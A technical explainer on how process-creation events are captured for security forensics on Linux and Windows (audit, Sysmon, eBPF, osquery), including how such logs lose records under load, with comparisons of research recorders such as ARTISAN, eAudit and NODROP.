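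In one of the test attacks, an intruder gave himself permission to edit a shared document on a home hub and inserted a macro, a small program inside the document. The macro created a script, shell.sh, which collected mail and contacts into a file named secret.txt and copied it to a shared folder. ARTISAN found the intruder's network address in a changed configuration file, the name shell.sh in the macro, and the names of the mail and contact files in the script. It linked the two copies of secret.txt by their matching contents. The resulting graph had nine nodes, all part of the attack, out of more than 16,000 in the full graph.

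None of this required catching shell.sh while it ran. But a link drawn from a script's text shows only what the script would do if it ran, and ARTISAN does not obtain the script's PID, how often it ran or exactly when. To establish that a program ran, ARTISAN checks /proc for an entry, and the entry for a script that finishes in seconds will usually be gone before the next snapshot.

Yu and colleagues compared ARTISAN with three systems that record events, across five devices and 16 attacks. Precision is the share of files in the final graph that belonged to the attack, and recall is the share of the attack's files that the graph included. The storage figures cover one week on the home hub.

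| System | Added processor time | Storage | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARTISAN | 3.7% | 580 MB | 93.9% | 98.8% |
| eAudit | 5.5% | 1,922 MB | 75.1% | 95.6% |
| ALchemist | 43.4% | 3,230 MB | 78.4% | 95.3% |
| CLARION | 45.5% | 11,303 MB | 75.1% | 95.2% |

The paper's headline figures, 8 percent of the processor overhead of earlier systems and 5 percent of their storage, come from the comparison with CLARION, which used the most resources of the three. ARTISAN used about two-thirds as much processor time as eAudit and 30 percent as much storage.

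The accuracy scores also favour ARTISAN somewhat, because Yu and colleagues converted the processes in the other systems' graphs into files before comparing them. The scores therefore measure how well each system found the files in an attack, not how well it recovered processes. ARTISAN found every relevant file in the 14 attacks on hubs and phones. In the two attacks on a personal computer, where the intruder injected code into the memory of running programs, its recall was 90 and 91 percent, compared with about 97 percent for eAudit.

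Houssel and colleagues object that ARTISAN detects only changes to files and misses other process and network activity. Gregg's curl request, for example, might not have changed any files. Houssel and colleagues' warning about steps taken between snapshots applies here too. If a program changes a setting and restores it 20 seconds later, the snapshots before and after may be identical.

Yu and colleagues configured ZFS to keep the contents of deleted files, so an attacker who creates a file and deletes it within the same minute still leaves a copy. They concede that this does not help if the attacker overwrites the file instead of deleting it. Typical attacks in the collections they examined did not overwrite files, but those attackers had no reason to plan around a snapshot every minute.

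## How process-creation events are recorded

The operating system generates a creation event while a process is starting, so using one involves less guesswork than working backward from exit records, memory remains or changed files. On Linux, these events usually come from the kernel's built-in audit system or from eBPF, which runs small monitoring programs inside the kernel. On Windows, they often come from Sysmon, a Microsoft monitoring tool.

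### Linux audit

The audit system records program starts only if an administrator adds a rule such as `-a always,exit -F arch=b64 -S execve`. Execve is the system call (a request to the kernel) that programs use for exec. The kernel then starts collecting details whenever a 64-bit program calls execve and writes them out when the call ends, according to the Ubuntu manual page for *auditctl*, the tool that loads rules. Many systems have a default rule that makes every new process skip audit processing to save a little time. The execve rule has no effect on new processes until the administrator removes that default rule.

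A message in the Linux-audit mailing list's *strange arguments in some EXEC audit events* contains the records from one real command. On 2 March 2009, at 13:48:41 UTC, a process called execve to run a shell, with instructions to run one further command and finish. The kernel wrote several records about this one call:

| Record | Contents |
| --- | --- |
| SYSCALL | execve succeeded; PID 23246; parent PID 20278; user root; command name sh; program file /bin/bash |
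| EXECVE | three arguments: sh, -c and the command for the shell to run |
| CWD | working directory /var/log/audit |
| PATH | the file /bin/sh |

The command name and the program file differ, presumably because /bin/sh was a link to bash on that machine. Process accounting would have kept only the name sh. The count in the SYSCALL record also includes a second PATH record, probably for the loader, a system file that helps start other programs. A reply in the Linux-audit mailing list's *Format of audit logs* (2007) explains that the kernel gathers details at several checkpoints as it handles a call. Some calls produce even more records, such as renaming a file, which produces eight according to Elastic.

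The third argument in the 2009 records, which appeared as 88 hexadecimal digits, puzzled the person who posted them. It decodes to `file -L /var/log/audit/audit.log 2>/dev/null`, a command that identifies the audit log's file type. Faith's *Linux/kernel/audit.c*, part of the kernel's auditing code, converts text to hexadecimal if it contains a space, a quotation mark or a control character. Red Hat's *Auditing the system* explains, for a similar field, that this stops users from influencing programs that read the log. Otherwise, someone could run a program with an argument that contained a line break followed by a fake record.

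All the records from the call share the label 1236001721.608:55239, which combines the time in seconds since 1970 with a serial number. This label is unique to each system call, so a collector can use it to group the records. The serial number could also help put Gregg's burst of eight commands in order, which the whole-second start times in process accounting cannot do.

The SYSCALL record also includes the account the user originally logged in with. Every process inherits this value, even after the user switches accounts, so it can link a command to a login when a parent process is missing from the log.

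The kernel fills in the PID, the parent's PID and the program name from its own entry for the process making the call, which still exists at that point. It then puts the record in a queue. A kernel thread sends queued records to the collector over a netlink socket, a channel between the kernel and ordinary programs. The collector is normally auditd, which writes the records to /var/log/audit/audit.log. The command may have ended by then, but the record is already complete. If the queue fills up, the kernel may drop records. Paul Moore, who redesigned this part of the kernel, added separate queues for records that the kernel must resend and for records made while no collector is listening.

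The last step, from auditd to the disk, also has a short delay. Red Hat recommends forcing data onto the disk after every 100 records, as a compromise between safety and speed. If the machine crashes, the most recent records auditd received may therefore be missing from the file.

auditd's log is awkward to use for continuous monitoring. Each event can take up several lines, and lines from different events can be mixed together or out of order. Slack's *Syscall Auditing at Scale* describes go-audit, a collector that the messaging company wrote to replace auditd. It combines the records of each event into one and sends the result to a central system, where an intruder on the original machine cannot delete it. With about 5,500 machines, Slack collected hundreds of gigabytes a day, or very roughly 35 to 180 megabytes per machine. Slack also used osquery but preferred a continuous stream for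 its servers, to avoid the gaps between readings.

### Sysmon

Sysmon consists of a driver that runs in the Windows kernel and a service that writes events to the Windows event log (Russinovich and Garnier, 2024, *Sysmon v15.15*). The driver loads early in the boot process, so it can capture activity before the service is ready and pass it to the service later.

Sysmon was a separate download until Microsoft built it into a test version of Windows 11, as described in *Announcing Windows 11 Insider Preview Build 26300.7733 (Dev Channel)* (2026). Microsoft has since included it in an update for Windows 11 version 26H1. The built-in version is off by default.

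Suppose someone types "whoami", a command that prints the current user's name, at a Windows command prompt. The command prompt, cmd.exe, calls CreateProcess, and Windows sets up the new process and its first thread. Before that thread starts running, Windows calls any functions that drivers have registered to be notified of new processes. This is the standard way for a driver to monitor process creation, and Sysmon presumably uses it.

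Microsoft's *CreateProcessNotifyEx routine* states that the driver's function runs in the thread that created the process. In this example, that thread belongs to cmd.exe, so whoami cannot start until the function finishes. The function can also block whoami by returning an error. The details Windows provides are guaranteed to be valid only while the function runs, so a driver that needs them later has to copy them.

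Sysmon records the creation of a process as Event ID 1. EventSentry's *Event ID 1* lists 23 fields, including the program's path, full command line, working directory, user and a hash of the program file. The hash can expose a malicious program whose name looks harmless. Sysmon also gives each process a globally unique identifier (GUID), which distinguishes it from other processes that have used the same PID.

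The event also contains the parent's GUID, path, command line and user. If the event for cmd.exe were missing, the event for whoami would still show that cmd.exe started it and which arguments cmd.exe was run with. In the earlier example of processes A to E, D's event would similarly preserve C's command line if C's event were missing. But it would not identify B, because each event describes only a process and its parent.

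When a process ends, Sysmon can record an exit event, Event ID 5, with the time, PID, GUID and program path. The start and exit events for a process have the same GUID, and the difference between their times is the process's lifetime, as techbrunch's *sysmon events* notes. But the sample configuration that Russinovich and Garnier provide turns exit events off by including only exits that match an empty list of rules. An administrator who copies this sample will get start events but no lifetimes.

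### eBPF

eBPF lets an administrator load a small program into the Linux kernel and attach it to a chosen point in the kernel's code. After checking that the program is safe, the kernel runs it every time execution reaches that point. There are suitable points for fork, exec and exit, and a monitoring tool can attach to any of them. The attached program copies details into a buffer that it shares with the collector.

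*execsnoop* (Gregg, 2016) attaches one program to the start of execve and another to its return. The first copies the PID, the parent's PID, the path of the requested program and each of its arguments. The second copies the return value, which shows whether the call succeeded. For the shell command from 2009, this version would put four events in the buffer, one each for /bin/sh, -c, the text of the command and the result. The collector holds the first three until the result arrives, then prints a single line.

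To keep the events small, execsnoop copies at most 128 bytes of each argument and, by default, no more than 19 arguments after the program's path. The 2009 command fits within these limits, but attackers sometimes pass an entire encoded script to a shell as one argument. Execsnoop would then record that the shell ran but save only the beginning of the script.

The arguments recorded for a command can also differ between the start and end of the call. In a 2020 message to the Linux-audit mailing list, a user described running a script named toolkit-version-show. A tool that watches system calls showed a request to run the script, but the audit log recorded Perl, with the script's path as an argument. Both records were correct, because the kernel found that the script needed Perl and started Perl instead. A tool that copies the arguments at the start of the call, as execsnoop does, records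 the request, while the audit log is written at the end and records what the kernel ran.

### Why lifetime stops mattering

All three systems record a process as part of starting it. With Linux audit, the process calling execve runs the kernel code that makes the record before the new program's first instruction. An eBPF program attached to execve also runs as part of the call. On Windows, the creating thread runs the driver's function before the new process can run.

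A process that runs for 50 milliseconds produces the same kind of creation record as one that runs for a year, whereas a snapshot taken every minute would almost always miss the shorter process. Whether the record is saved depends on how it gets from the kernel to the disk.

Creation events also avoid the length bias of snapshots. In the earlier example of 1,000 short processes and 10 long ones, the short ones produce 1,000 creation events. The long ones produce one event each, or none if they started before recording began.

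The overhead of recording rises with the number of processes that start. Gregg's 2018 version of execsnoop is expected to have negligible overhead at the usual rate of fewer than 100 exec calls a second. Gregg recommends testing it before using it on machines that start processes much faster, such as those that compile large programs.

### What each kind of event leaves out

A tool can only record the events it watches for. The table compares four Linux methods, including process accounting.

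| Method | Process that forks but never calls exec | Failed attempt to run a program | Lifetime |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linux audit with an execve rule | missing | recorded and marked as failed | missing |
| execsnoop, 2016 | missing | recorded only on request | missing |
| execsnoop, 2018 | missing | recorded but not marked as failed | missing |
| Process accounting | recorded | missing | recorded |

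Forking without calling exec is common. Web servers often fork copies of themselves to handle requests, and a shell may fork a copy of itself to run a group of commands. If D in the earlier example were a forked copy of C, an exec-only log would have no entry for D. If D then wrote a suspicious file, an investigator with its PID would find no record of D starting. If E called exec, its record would list D as its parent, but no record would link D to C.

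Windows has a similar gap. Microsoft's page on the driver notification states that Windows does not send it for "cloned" processes, which are copies of existing ones. A tool that relies only on this notification will miss them.

Even when a process does call exec, the record may list the wrong parent. Linux audit and execsnoop both read the parent's PID at the time of the exec, which comes after the fork. If C forks D and exits before D calls exec, the kernel reassigns D to init, and the record lists init as D's parent. Programs often start background services this way. The fork event avoids the problem because the process that calls fork is the creator.

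In Linux audit, the SYSCALL record for a fork links the two processes by including the creator's PID and, as the return value, the child's PID. But programs can also create processes with other calls. In *How to track process invocation history using audit*, Grubb (2011), who maintains the audit tools, replied to a user who had received an error when trying to log every fork by one account. He suggested a rule for clone in case the programs were using that call instead. Programs also use clone to create threads, so this rule produces extra records that have to be filtered out.

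A log of exec calls does not give an accurate count of processes. It omits processes that are forked but never call exec, and it counts a process twice if it calls exec twice. Those two records have the same PID, so an investigator can usually tell that they describe one process running two programs in turn.

Failed attempts can inflate the count further. A program that has only a command's name may try to run the command from one directory after another until it succeeds, and each wrong guess is a failed call to execve. The 2018 version of execsnoop lists them the same way as successful calls. Failed calls can still be useful, since they may show what an intruder was trying to run.

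The wording of an audit rule can create other gaps. The rule given earlier covers only calls made through the 64-bit interface, so the Ubuntu manual recommends a second rule on machines that also support 32-bit programs. Neither rule covers execveat, a variant of execve that also starts programs.

Administrators sometimes filter out events to save space. Slack decided against filtering on its servers because an intruder could read the rules and evade them. For example, if a company logged only uses of curl because attackers had once used it, an intruder could choose one of the many other ways to download a file. Slack sent almost all events to its central system and searched for suspicious commands there, which also let it test new searches on old data.

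To measure a process's lifetime, a tool needs an exit event as well as a creation event. A Linux audit rule on the system call that a process makes to exit would record normal exits but miss processes killed by a signal, which never make that call. An eBPF program attached to the kernel's exit point records both kinds of exit. Process accounting does too, and an investigator can match its records to creation events by PID and approximate start time.

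### Event tables in osquery

osquery's process_events table holds starts that osquery has already recorded, so a scheduled query can return processes that have since ended. A query on the processes table, even on the same schedule, returns only those still running.

The osquery documentation includes a sample record of the command "curl google.com". The command started nine seconds before osquery logged it. It had probably finished long before the query ran, but its path, PID and command line were all in the table.

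However, the fields for curl's parent and working directory are blank. The audit system normally provides both, so curl's short runtime alone does not explain their absence. An investigator reading this record would know that curl ran but not what started it.

On Linux, osquery's process_events table gets its data from the audit system. osquery and auditd compete for the same connection to the kernel, so the documentation advises against running both. On kernels 4.18 and later, osquery can use eBPF instead and store the results in a separate table, bpf_process_events. The eBPF method copies text into 4,096-byte slots, so it can record much longer arguments than execsnoop, which has a 128-byte limit.

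Those larger slots use more memory, and osquery reserves them for every processor the machine could have, including any that an administrator might add while it is running. Some virtual machines report 128 possible processors, so osquery would reserve 32 times as many slots there as on a machine with four. The default settings are low to limit this memory use.

On macOS, osquery reads from a different audit system, which does not record program executions by default. One setting turns on exec events alone, and another adds forks and exits. According to the documentation, finding a process's parent may require fork events in future versions.

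### Late enrichment

Some collectors receive only a PID from the kernel and have to look up other details about the process. Adding details to an event this way is called enrichment. If the collector reads them from /proc after the event, it has the same problem as a snapshot, because the lookup works only if the process still exists.

Suppose a process calls exec and the kernel sends an event with its PID. The event waits until the collector reads it. The collector then looks in the process's /proc directory for its command line and its parent's PID. If the process has ended and its parent has reaped it, the directory no longer exists and the collector must leave both fields blank. If the process is a zombie, the collector can still find the parent's PID, but the command line is empty.

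An early version of execsnoop can miss details of short-lived processes. According to Gregg's manual page, *execsnoop*, the tool receives exec events immediately but reads the parent's PID and the arguments from /proc afterwards, so it may print question marks in their place if a process is "very short-lived". Gregg describes the tool as "a hack" and recommends other tools to anyone who needs more reliability.

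Let d be the delay between the exec and the lookup. The collector can find the details only if the process lives longer than d after the exec. If the delays follow an exponential distribution with a mean of μ, the chance of success for a process that lives for a time L after the exec is:

P(details found) = 1 − exp(−L/μ)

With an average delay of 5 milliseconds, the collector would find the details of nearly every process that lives for 50 milliseconds, but only 33 percent of those that live for 2 milliseconds. If the collector falls behind and the average delay rises to 100 milliseconds, the figures drop to 39 percent and 2 percent.

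Late enrichment therefore works much better than a snapshot every minute, but it works less well when the machine is busy. A burst of short commands creates many events at once, so the collector takes longer to reach each one, and more of the processes have exited by then. The collector still has a PID and a time for each event it receives, so an investigator at least knows that something ran.

Wrong details can do more harm than missing ones, and nothing in the log marks them as doubtful. If C starts D and exits before the collector looks up D, the collector finds init listed as D's parent. If D calls exec again before the lookup, the collector attaches the second command line to the first event. Less often, D ends and the kernel reuses its PID before the lookup, so the collector attaches the new process's details to D's event.

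Process details can also be missing for reasons other than a short lifetime. In *Why are some events in my socket dataset missing process info*, a January 2021 discussion on Elastic's forum, bolemebrige reported that Auditbeat, a program that collects security events, recorded some network connections without a process name and others without a name or PID. A reply pointed to a known problem with how Auditbeat looked up process details, but the discussion ended without a confirmed cause.

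In bolemebrige's first example, seven records with no process name have the same PID, 20840, and span 95 seconds. Unless the PID was reused or incorrect, the process lived at least that long, which should have been enough time to look up its name. Some of the other blanks could be from short-lived processes that exited before their names were looked up, but these probably aren't.

### Copying details early and keeping a cache

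The most direct remedy is to copy the details when the event happens. Linux audit does this for each record, and the 2016 version of execsnoop does it for arguments and normally for the parent's PID. On some kernels, the eBPF program reads the parent's PID as zero, so the collector looks it up in /proc instead. According to a comment in the code, short-lived processes may have exited by then. If the lookup fails, execsnoop prints a question mark.

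Copying everything at once isn't always practical, because the process has to wait for the copying to finish. Sysmon, for example, checks the digital signatures of newly loaded drivers later to avoid slowing the system down. If someone has deleted the file by then, Sysmon notes that in the event, so a reader can tell that the check came too late, which a blank field wouldn't show.

Other details are not stored in the kernel. On Linux, usually only the software that manages containers stores a container's name, so a collector has to query that software or keep its own list. The lookup can fail if the container closes first.

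The collector can also keep a cache of details about processes it has already seen. When a creation event arrives, the collector saves the PID and program name. When a later event contains that PID, the collector looks up the name in the cache, even if the process ended long ago.

CrowdSec's *auditd logs*, a configuration file for software that searches logs for attacks, uses this method to identify parents. For each execve record, it stores the program's name under its PID, then looks up the parent's PID among the names it stored earlier. In the example of processes A to E, it would store C's name at second 20 and could identify C as D's parent at any later time, provided D's record contained C's PID.

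The cache can only contain processes whose creation events reached the collector. If the collector receives only exec events, a parent that never called exec after being forked will have no entry of its own. A parent that started before the collector will also be missing, unless the collector first fills the cache from a snapshot.

The timing of deletion also matters. If the collector deletes C's entry as soon as C exits, a delayed event that mentions C will have no match. If it keeps the entry for too long, the kernel may reuse C's PID. A new process with that PID will overwrite the entry when it calls exec, but a forked process that never calls exec will appear under C's name. Exit events make this easier, because the collector can mark C as ended at second 23, keep its details for delayed events, and not match them to anything that happened later.

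## How event streams lose records under load

On a busy machine, the kernel can produce event records faster than the collector reads them. It has limited room for unread records, so some never reach the collector.

### How the buffer fills

New records wait in a buffer until the collector takes them out. If the collector briefly falls behind, the buffer holds the extra records until the collector catches up.

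Suppose records arrive at a rate a, the collector drains them at a rate s, and the buffer has room for B records. If a is greater than s, the number waiting grows by a − s every second, so an empty buffer fills after:

time to fill = B / (a − s)

If the buffer holds 8,192 records and 20,000 arrive each second while the collector drains 12,000, the backlog grows by 8,000 records a second and fills the buffer in 1.02 seconds. After that, the collector makes room for only 12,000 of every 20,000 new records. If the kernel drops the rest, it loses 40 percent of new records until the burst ends.

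That share is 1 − s/a, and B does not appear in it. A bigger buffer postpones the loss, which is enough for a short burst but makes little difference in a long one:

| Length of burst | Share lost, room for 8,192 | Share lost, room for 65,536 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 second | none | none |
| 3 seconds | 26% | none |
| 10 seconds | 36% | 7% |
| 60 seconds | 39% | 35% |

Sekar, Kimm and Aich (2024) also found, in *eAudit*, that enlarging the buffer reduced losses in their short tests but not in the longer ones.

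The buffer also takes time to empty. If arrivals fall to 2,000 records a second after the burst, the collector takes about 0.8 seconds to clear 8,192 waiting records. If another burst starts within that time, the buffer has less free space than it had at the start of the first.

### Why short processes are a demanding load

Starting and ending a process produces roughly the same number of events however long the process lives. If each process produces r records and lives for a time L, and c processor cores run such processes one after another, the arrival rate is:

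a = c × r / L

Halving the lifetime of each process therefore doubles the rate at which events arrive. When Houssel and colleagues ran echo, a command that prints a line of text, 50,000 times, one recorder produced 4.1 million events, or about 82 per run. Its list of 81 system calls included the ones a program makes to open files and set up memory as it loads.

If a program makes 82 calls and each run takes a millisecond, a single core running it repeatedly produces 82,000 events a second. A program that makes the same 82 calls and then calculates for a minute averages 1.4 events a second. The short processes that snapshots miss therefore put the most load on an event stream.

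Recording only exec calls produces far fewer records, but it can still overload the collector. The shell command from 2009 produced five audit records, so one core running a similar command every millisecond would produce 5,000 a second. Three such cores would produce 15,000 a second, which exceeds the collector's 12,000 in the example above.

Starting many processes is less of a problem if they do a lot of computation. One of Sekar and colleagues' tests was compiling the Linux kernel, a job that spends most of its time on computation and makes relatively few system calls. The open-source tool sysdig, which records system calls, mostly kept up during this test, although it lost many events in the others.

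### Dropping, slowing or halting

When the buffer is full, the system can drop new records, make the processes that generate them wait, or stop the machine. Linux audit can do any of these, depending on its settings.

By default, the kernel holds at most 64 waiting records. Grubb warns in *audit_set_backlog_limit(3)* that this limit "can potentially be overrun by bursts of activity". At five records per command, about 13 commands would fill the queue if auditd read nothing in the meantime. Gregg's burst of eight commands in 46 milliseconds would produce 40 records, which would fit. An administrator can raise the limit with `auditctl -b` or remove it by setting it to zero, in which case the queue is limited by the kernel's memory.

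When the queue is over its limit, the kernel code in *audit.c*, originally by Faith, first wakes the thread that sends records to auditd. It then makes the process that triggered the new record wait, for up to 60 seconds by default. If space opens up in that time, the process continues and the kernel creates the record. Otherwise, the kernel drops the record and adds one to a counter. auditd never has to wait, because it empties the queue.

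The manual page *auditctl(8)* documents the settings that control this:

| Response to a full queue | Setting | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drop | `--backlog_wait_time 0`, with `-f 0` or `-f 1` | The kernel discards the record immediately. With `-f 1`, the default, it also logs a warning. |
| Slow | `--backlog_wait_time` above zero | The process sleeps until there is room or the time runs out. |
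| Halt | `-f 2` | The kernel stops the machine when it would otherwise drop a record. |

Making processes wait reduces the arrival rate to what the collector can handle. In the example above, the processes would produce 12,000 records a second instead of 20,000, so their work would take 67 percent longer. Without waiting, the stream would lose 40 percent of the records.

Halting suits sites that would rather lose service than run without records, and *auditctl(8)* says secure environments will probably choose it. But halting does not save the records already waiting in memory, and anyone who can overload the queue for long enough can stop the machine.

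According to the source code, when the queue is full and `-f 1` is set, the kernel stops before creating the record and logs only a warning with the reason and some totals. The record is therefore lost, although the manual page *audit_set_failure(3)* gives the impression that `-f 1` saves it by writing it to the system log. The kernel does try to write complete records to the system log when it has trouble delivering them to auditd.

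An administrator can also cap the number of records per second with `auditctl -r`. According to a comment in the source code, the cap protects against deliberate overload but causes the kernel to drop records. By default there is no cap.

The command `auditctl -s` shows the number of dropped records as "lost", along with the number currently waiting. The manual page attributes lost records to a full queue, but according to the source code, the counter also rises when memory runs out or the rate exceeds the cap. The counter doesn't show which records are missing or, since one command produces several records, how many commands are missing.

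A second counter, described in Arch Linux's *audit_reset_backlog_wait_time_actual(3)*, adds up the time system calls have spent waiting for space. An administrator needs both counters because, with the default wait, "lost" can stay at zero while programs run far more slowly than usual.

A log can be incomplete even when "lost" is zero. In *What constitutes -f failure?* (2013), Grubb pointed out that the `-f` setting applies only to the kernel, and that auditd has its own settings for errors on its side. Other collectors can also fall behind. According to the documentation for Slack's *go-audit*, the error "no buffer space available" means the program is receiving data more slowly than the machine generates it. The documentation recommends reducing the amount of data first and enlarging the receiving buffer only if that isn't possible.

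### Losses with a script that runs echo

Sekar and colleagues tested four recorders on a two-core, laptop-class processor. One workload was a script that ran echo repeatedly, to imitate typical shell scripts. Another, called postmark, imitated a mail server by creating, reading and deleting files. They knew in advance how many system calls each workload would make, so they could calculate how many were missing from the logs.

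They configured sysdig and auditd to record 80 kinds of system call, including every read and write. A log of process starts needs far fewer, so the losses they measured are higher than such a log would have under the same load. They tried every setting that affected performance and kept the best.

sysdig lost events at full speed. Sekar and colleagues then added pauses to the workloads, and sysdig recorded everything once they ran about three times slower. auditd needed no added pauses and lost nothing, but it slowed the echo script about five times and postmark about eight times. CamFlow, a research system that records how data moves between processes and files, lost about two-thirds of the file creations and deletions in postmark. It needed the echo script to run about eight times slower, and postmark 16 times slower, before it could keep up.

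They also measured how many records were in memory at a given moment. They killed the workload at a random time, noted the length of the log, and waited for the recorder to finish writing. The averages over ten repetitions were:

| Recorder | Records still in memory, echo script | Records still in memory, postmark |
| --- | --- | --- |
| sysdig | 70,164 | 51,955 |
| auditd | 87,963 | 79,067 |
| CamFlow | about 280,000 | about 435,000 |

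An intruder who gains control of the machine can kill the recorder before it writes the records still in memory to disk. Those records would cover up to about the last second, which could include the break-in itself, so even a recorder that loses nothing in normal operation can lose the most important part of the log.

eAudit, the recorder that Sekar and colleagues built, reduces both problems. Its records average 17 bytes per system call, compared with 175 for sysdig and 850 for auditd. On their newer test machine, placing a message in the shared buffer took about 0.8 microseconds and waking the collector took 2.9. Doing both for every call would limit the system to about 270,000 calls a second. eAudit instead groups 100 calls into a message and wakes the collector once every eight messages, which brings the cost down to about 0.01 microseconds per call.

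Grouping calls keeps some of them in memory longer, so eAudit sends exec calls on immediately and holds any other event for at most about 16 milliseconds. In single-core tests, between 355 and 940 events were in memory at a time, and no more than 11 of them were of the most critical kinds.

On a machine with 12 cores, eAudit lost nothing in any of seven workloads, one of which made about 17 million calls a second. sysdig lost over 95 percent in its worst case. In *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging*, Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues (2025) later ran the same workloads with 16 threads on a virtual machine with 36 logical cores. eAudit lost 0.16 percent of the data from the echo script and 4.9 percent from a program that read and wrote in a tight loop. They were presenting a competing recorder, but their result is plausible because Sekar and colleagues had themselves warned that eAudit might need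 changes for machines with more than a dozen cores.

### One noisy program

The processes on a machine normally share one collector, so one busy program can make it lose records about all the others. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (*Auditing Frameworks Need Resource Isolation*, 2023) measured this loss with a script that started one process per core. Each process alternated between writing data and counting, and they varied the proportion of writes to control how many events it produced. Each run lasted 30 seconds.

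With one core, sysdig dropped 31 percent of events on a virtual machine and 33 percent on a physical one. With 32 cores, it dropped 98.5 and 98.9 percent, respectively. The figure in the paper's introduction, "up to 90%", is lower than these results. Linux audit dropped nearly all events once the script reached 1 percent of its top speed.

The increase in loss from one core to 32 roughly matches the formula for the share lost. With one core producing events, sysdig's collector lost 33 percent of them and handled 67 percent. The collector has a single thread, so extra cores produce more events without helping to handle them. If 32 cores produce 32 times as many events, the collector handles about 2 percent and loses 98 percent.

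Jiang and colleagues also tried the largest buffers the machines could support, which for sysdig were 768 megabytes per core. On 32 cores, sysdig still dropped 86 to 88 percent of records. At 175 bytes per record, each buffer holds about 4.4 million records, and each core was producing up to 1.6 million a second, so even an empty buffer would fill about three seconds into the 30-second run. The larger buffer also made the system produce events 35 percent more slowly.

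The recorder NODROP gives each thread its own buffer. When a thread's buffer fills, NODROP interrupts the thread and uses that thread's share of processor time to process the records before letting it continue. A thread that produces a very large number of events therefore slows itself down and cannot displace records about other programs. In its developers' tests, NODROP dropped no records in any configuration. Applications took on average 6.6 percent longer with NODROP than with no recorder, and 6.3 percent less time than with sysdig.

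Making processes wait for a shared collector can let one application unfairly slow another. Jiang and colleagues modified sysdig to block processes instead of dropping their records, then ran two web applications on one server. When one application was very busy, the other's performance fell by as much as 84 percent, even though Linux limited each application's share of the processor. Those limits didn't cover the collector's work, so recording the busy application's activity slowed the other application.

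### Losses in tools that build graphs

Houssel and colleagues tested five research systems in 2026. Four of them build a provenance graph as they record, while eAudit outputs a plain stream of events. The workloads included 50,000 runs of echo, 50,000 web connections and the writing of 50,000 files. Each system ran with its default settings on its own virtual machine. To estimate the loss, the researchers chose one kind of event for each workload, such as process creation, and compared the number recorded with the number that must have occurred.

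| System | Share of events lost |
| --- | --- |
| eAudit | none in any workload |
| CamFlow | none with echo, 95–96% in the other two |
| SPADE | 91–99% |
| ConProv | more than 97% |

The fourth graph-building system, ProvBPF, also lost a large share. Losses in the four ranged from 90 to 100 percent in most workloads.

CamFlow had a perfect score with echo, but in the earlier study it kept up with a similar script only after an eightfold slowdown. Sekar and colleagues counted exec calls on a two-core machine, whereas Houssel and colleagues counted process creations on different hardware. CamFlow runs a collector thread on each core, so a machine with more cores may have helped it. A different machine or workload could reverse the result again.

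The processor overhead of the four lossy systems is hard to interpret. A recorder that discards most events does less work than one that processes them all, so a low figure may reflect the missing data. eAudit's figures of 5.9 percent for web connections and 12 percent for files are easier to trust because it recorded everything. However, eAudit leaves building a graph for later, and the study did not measure how long that would take for its 4.1 million events.

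### Why auditd lost nothing and SPADE lost almost everything

In one study, SPADE lost at least 91 percent of the events it gets from auditd, but in the other, auditd lost none. Two differences between the studies probably explain most of this gap.

Sekar and colleagues tuned auditd for the best performance. They found 88,000 records in memory, so they had probably raised the queue limit far above 64. Their version also slowed the echo script fivefold, as happens when the kernel makes processes wait for space in the queue. Houssel and colleagues kept the default settings, as many users would. They measured an overhead of 13.4 percent for SPADE with echo, but counted only processor time. Sleeping processes use none, so we can't tell from this figure whether the kernel was making processes wait in their test too.

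The studies also counted events at different points. Sekar and colleagues counted them in auditd's log, while Houssel and colleagues counted them in SPADE's output, after SPADE had converted the audit records into a graph. If SPADE works more slowly than auditd, records can go missing between the two. The kernel slows processes only when its own queue is full, so it would not slow them when a later queue fills.

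Neither study separates these explanations, but an administrator could by counting records at each stage. If echo runs 50,000 times, "lost" stays at zero, and auditd's log contains all 50,000 exec calls but the graph contains only 5,000, the loss must have occurred after auditd. If auditd's log also contains only 5,000, the problem is in auditd or the kernel.

Other results show that auditd's ability to keep every record depends on how an administrator configures it. Jiang and colleagues measured near-total loss for Linux audit, and Zhao and colleagues found that QuickLog2, a modified version of Linux audit, lost 90 percent of the data from the echo script. Jiang and colleagues class Linux audit as a system that drops records to protect performance, although the current kernel source makes processes wait up to a minute before dropping records. A difference in settings or kernel version could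 explain the disagreement. Sekar and colleagues' result is therefore best read as showing that auditd can avoid losing records if it is allowed to slow the workload severely.

### How much data the streams produce

Even if a recorder keeps up, storing its output may be impractical. In Sekar and colleagues' tests, a three-minute run of postmark produced 9 GB of data from sysdig, 26 GB from auditd and 41 GB from CamFlow. They estimated that even at a tenth of sysdig's rate, one machine would produce over 400 GB a day. Slack's servers, which recorded a narrower set of events under ordinary loads, produced very roughly 35 to 180 MB each.

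A log of process starts lies between these extremes on a busy machine. The sample machine in the kernel documentation created about 114 processes and threads a second. If each were a process that called exec once, and each call took auditd's average of 850 bytes, the log would grow by about 8 GB a day. Process accounting would need at most 630 MB a day.

Reads and writes make up most of the volume in a full recording. The file-watching rules described in *auditctl(8)* leave out both calls because they "would overwhelm the logs", and instead check how a program opens a file. An investigator can see that a process opened a password file for reading, but not how many times the process read it.

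Smaller records save disk space, but they also reduce overhead and can help prevent data loss. Sekar and colleagues added meaningless padding to eAudit's records and found that its overhead rose with record size. On 12 busy cores, padding of 128 bytes or more overwhelmed the system, and it began to drop data. Compressing a log after it reaches the disk saves storage but comes too late to prevent these losses.

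### Filtering before capture

A recorder can also reduce the load by ignoring events nobody needs. This is easiest on servers that run many containers, if only one needs monitoring. On Linux, each container's processes belong to a control group, or cgroup, which the kernel can use to distinguish them from the processes in other containers.

Houssel and colleagues compared three places to apply such a filter. They ran the same workload in two containers and recorded only one of them. With the echo workload and the type of eBPF program they recommend, the results were:

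| Where the filter acts | Added processor time | Events written |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before capture: the kernel runs the recording program only for the chosen container | 0.45% | one container's |
| During capture: the program runs for every event and discards those from the other container | 0.85% | one container's |
| After capture: the collector receives every event and sorts them later | 1.66% | both containers' |

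Filtering can help prevent a full buffer only if it happens before capture, because events filtered later have already passed through the buffer. In the example with 20,000 records a second, suppose half came from a container that nobody needed to monitor. Excluding them before capture would cut the arrival rate to 10,000 a second, less than the 12,000 the collector can drain, and the loss would fall from 40 percent to zero.

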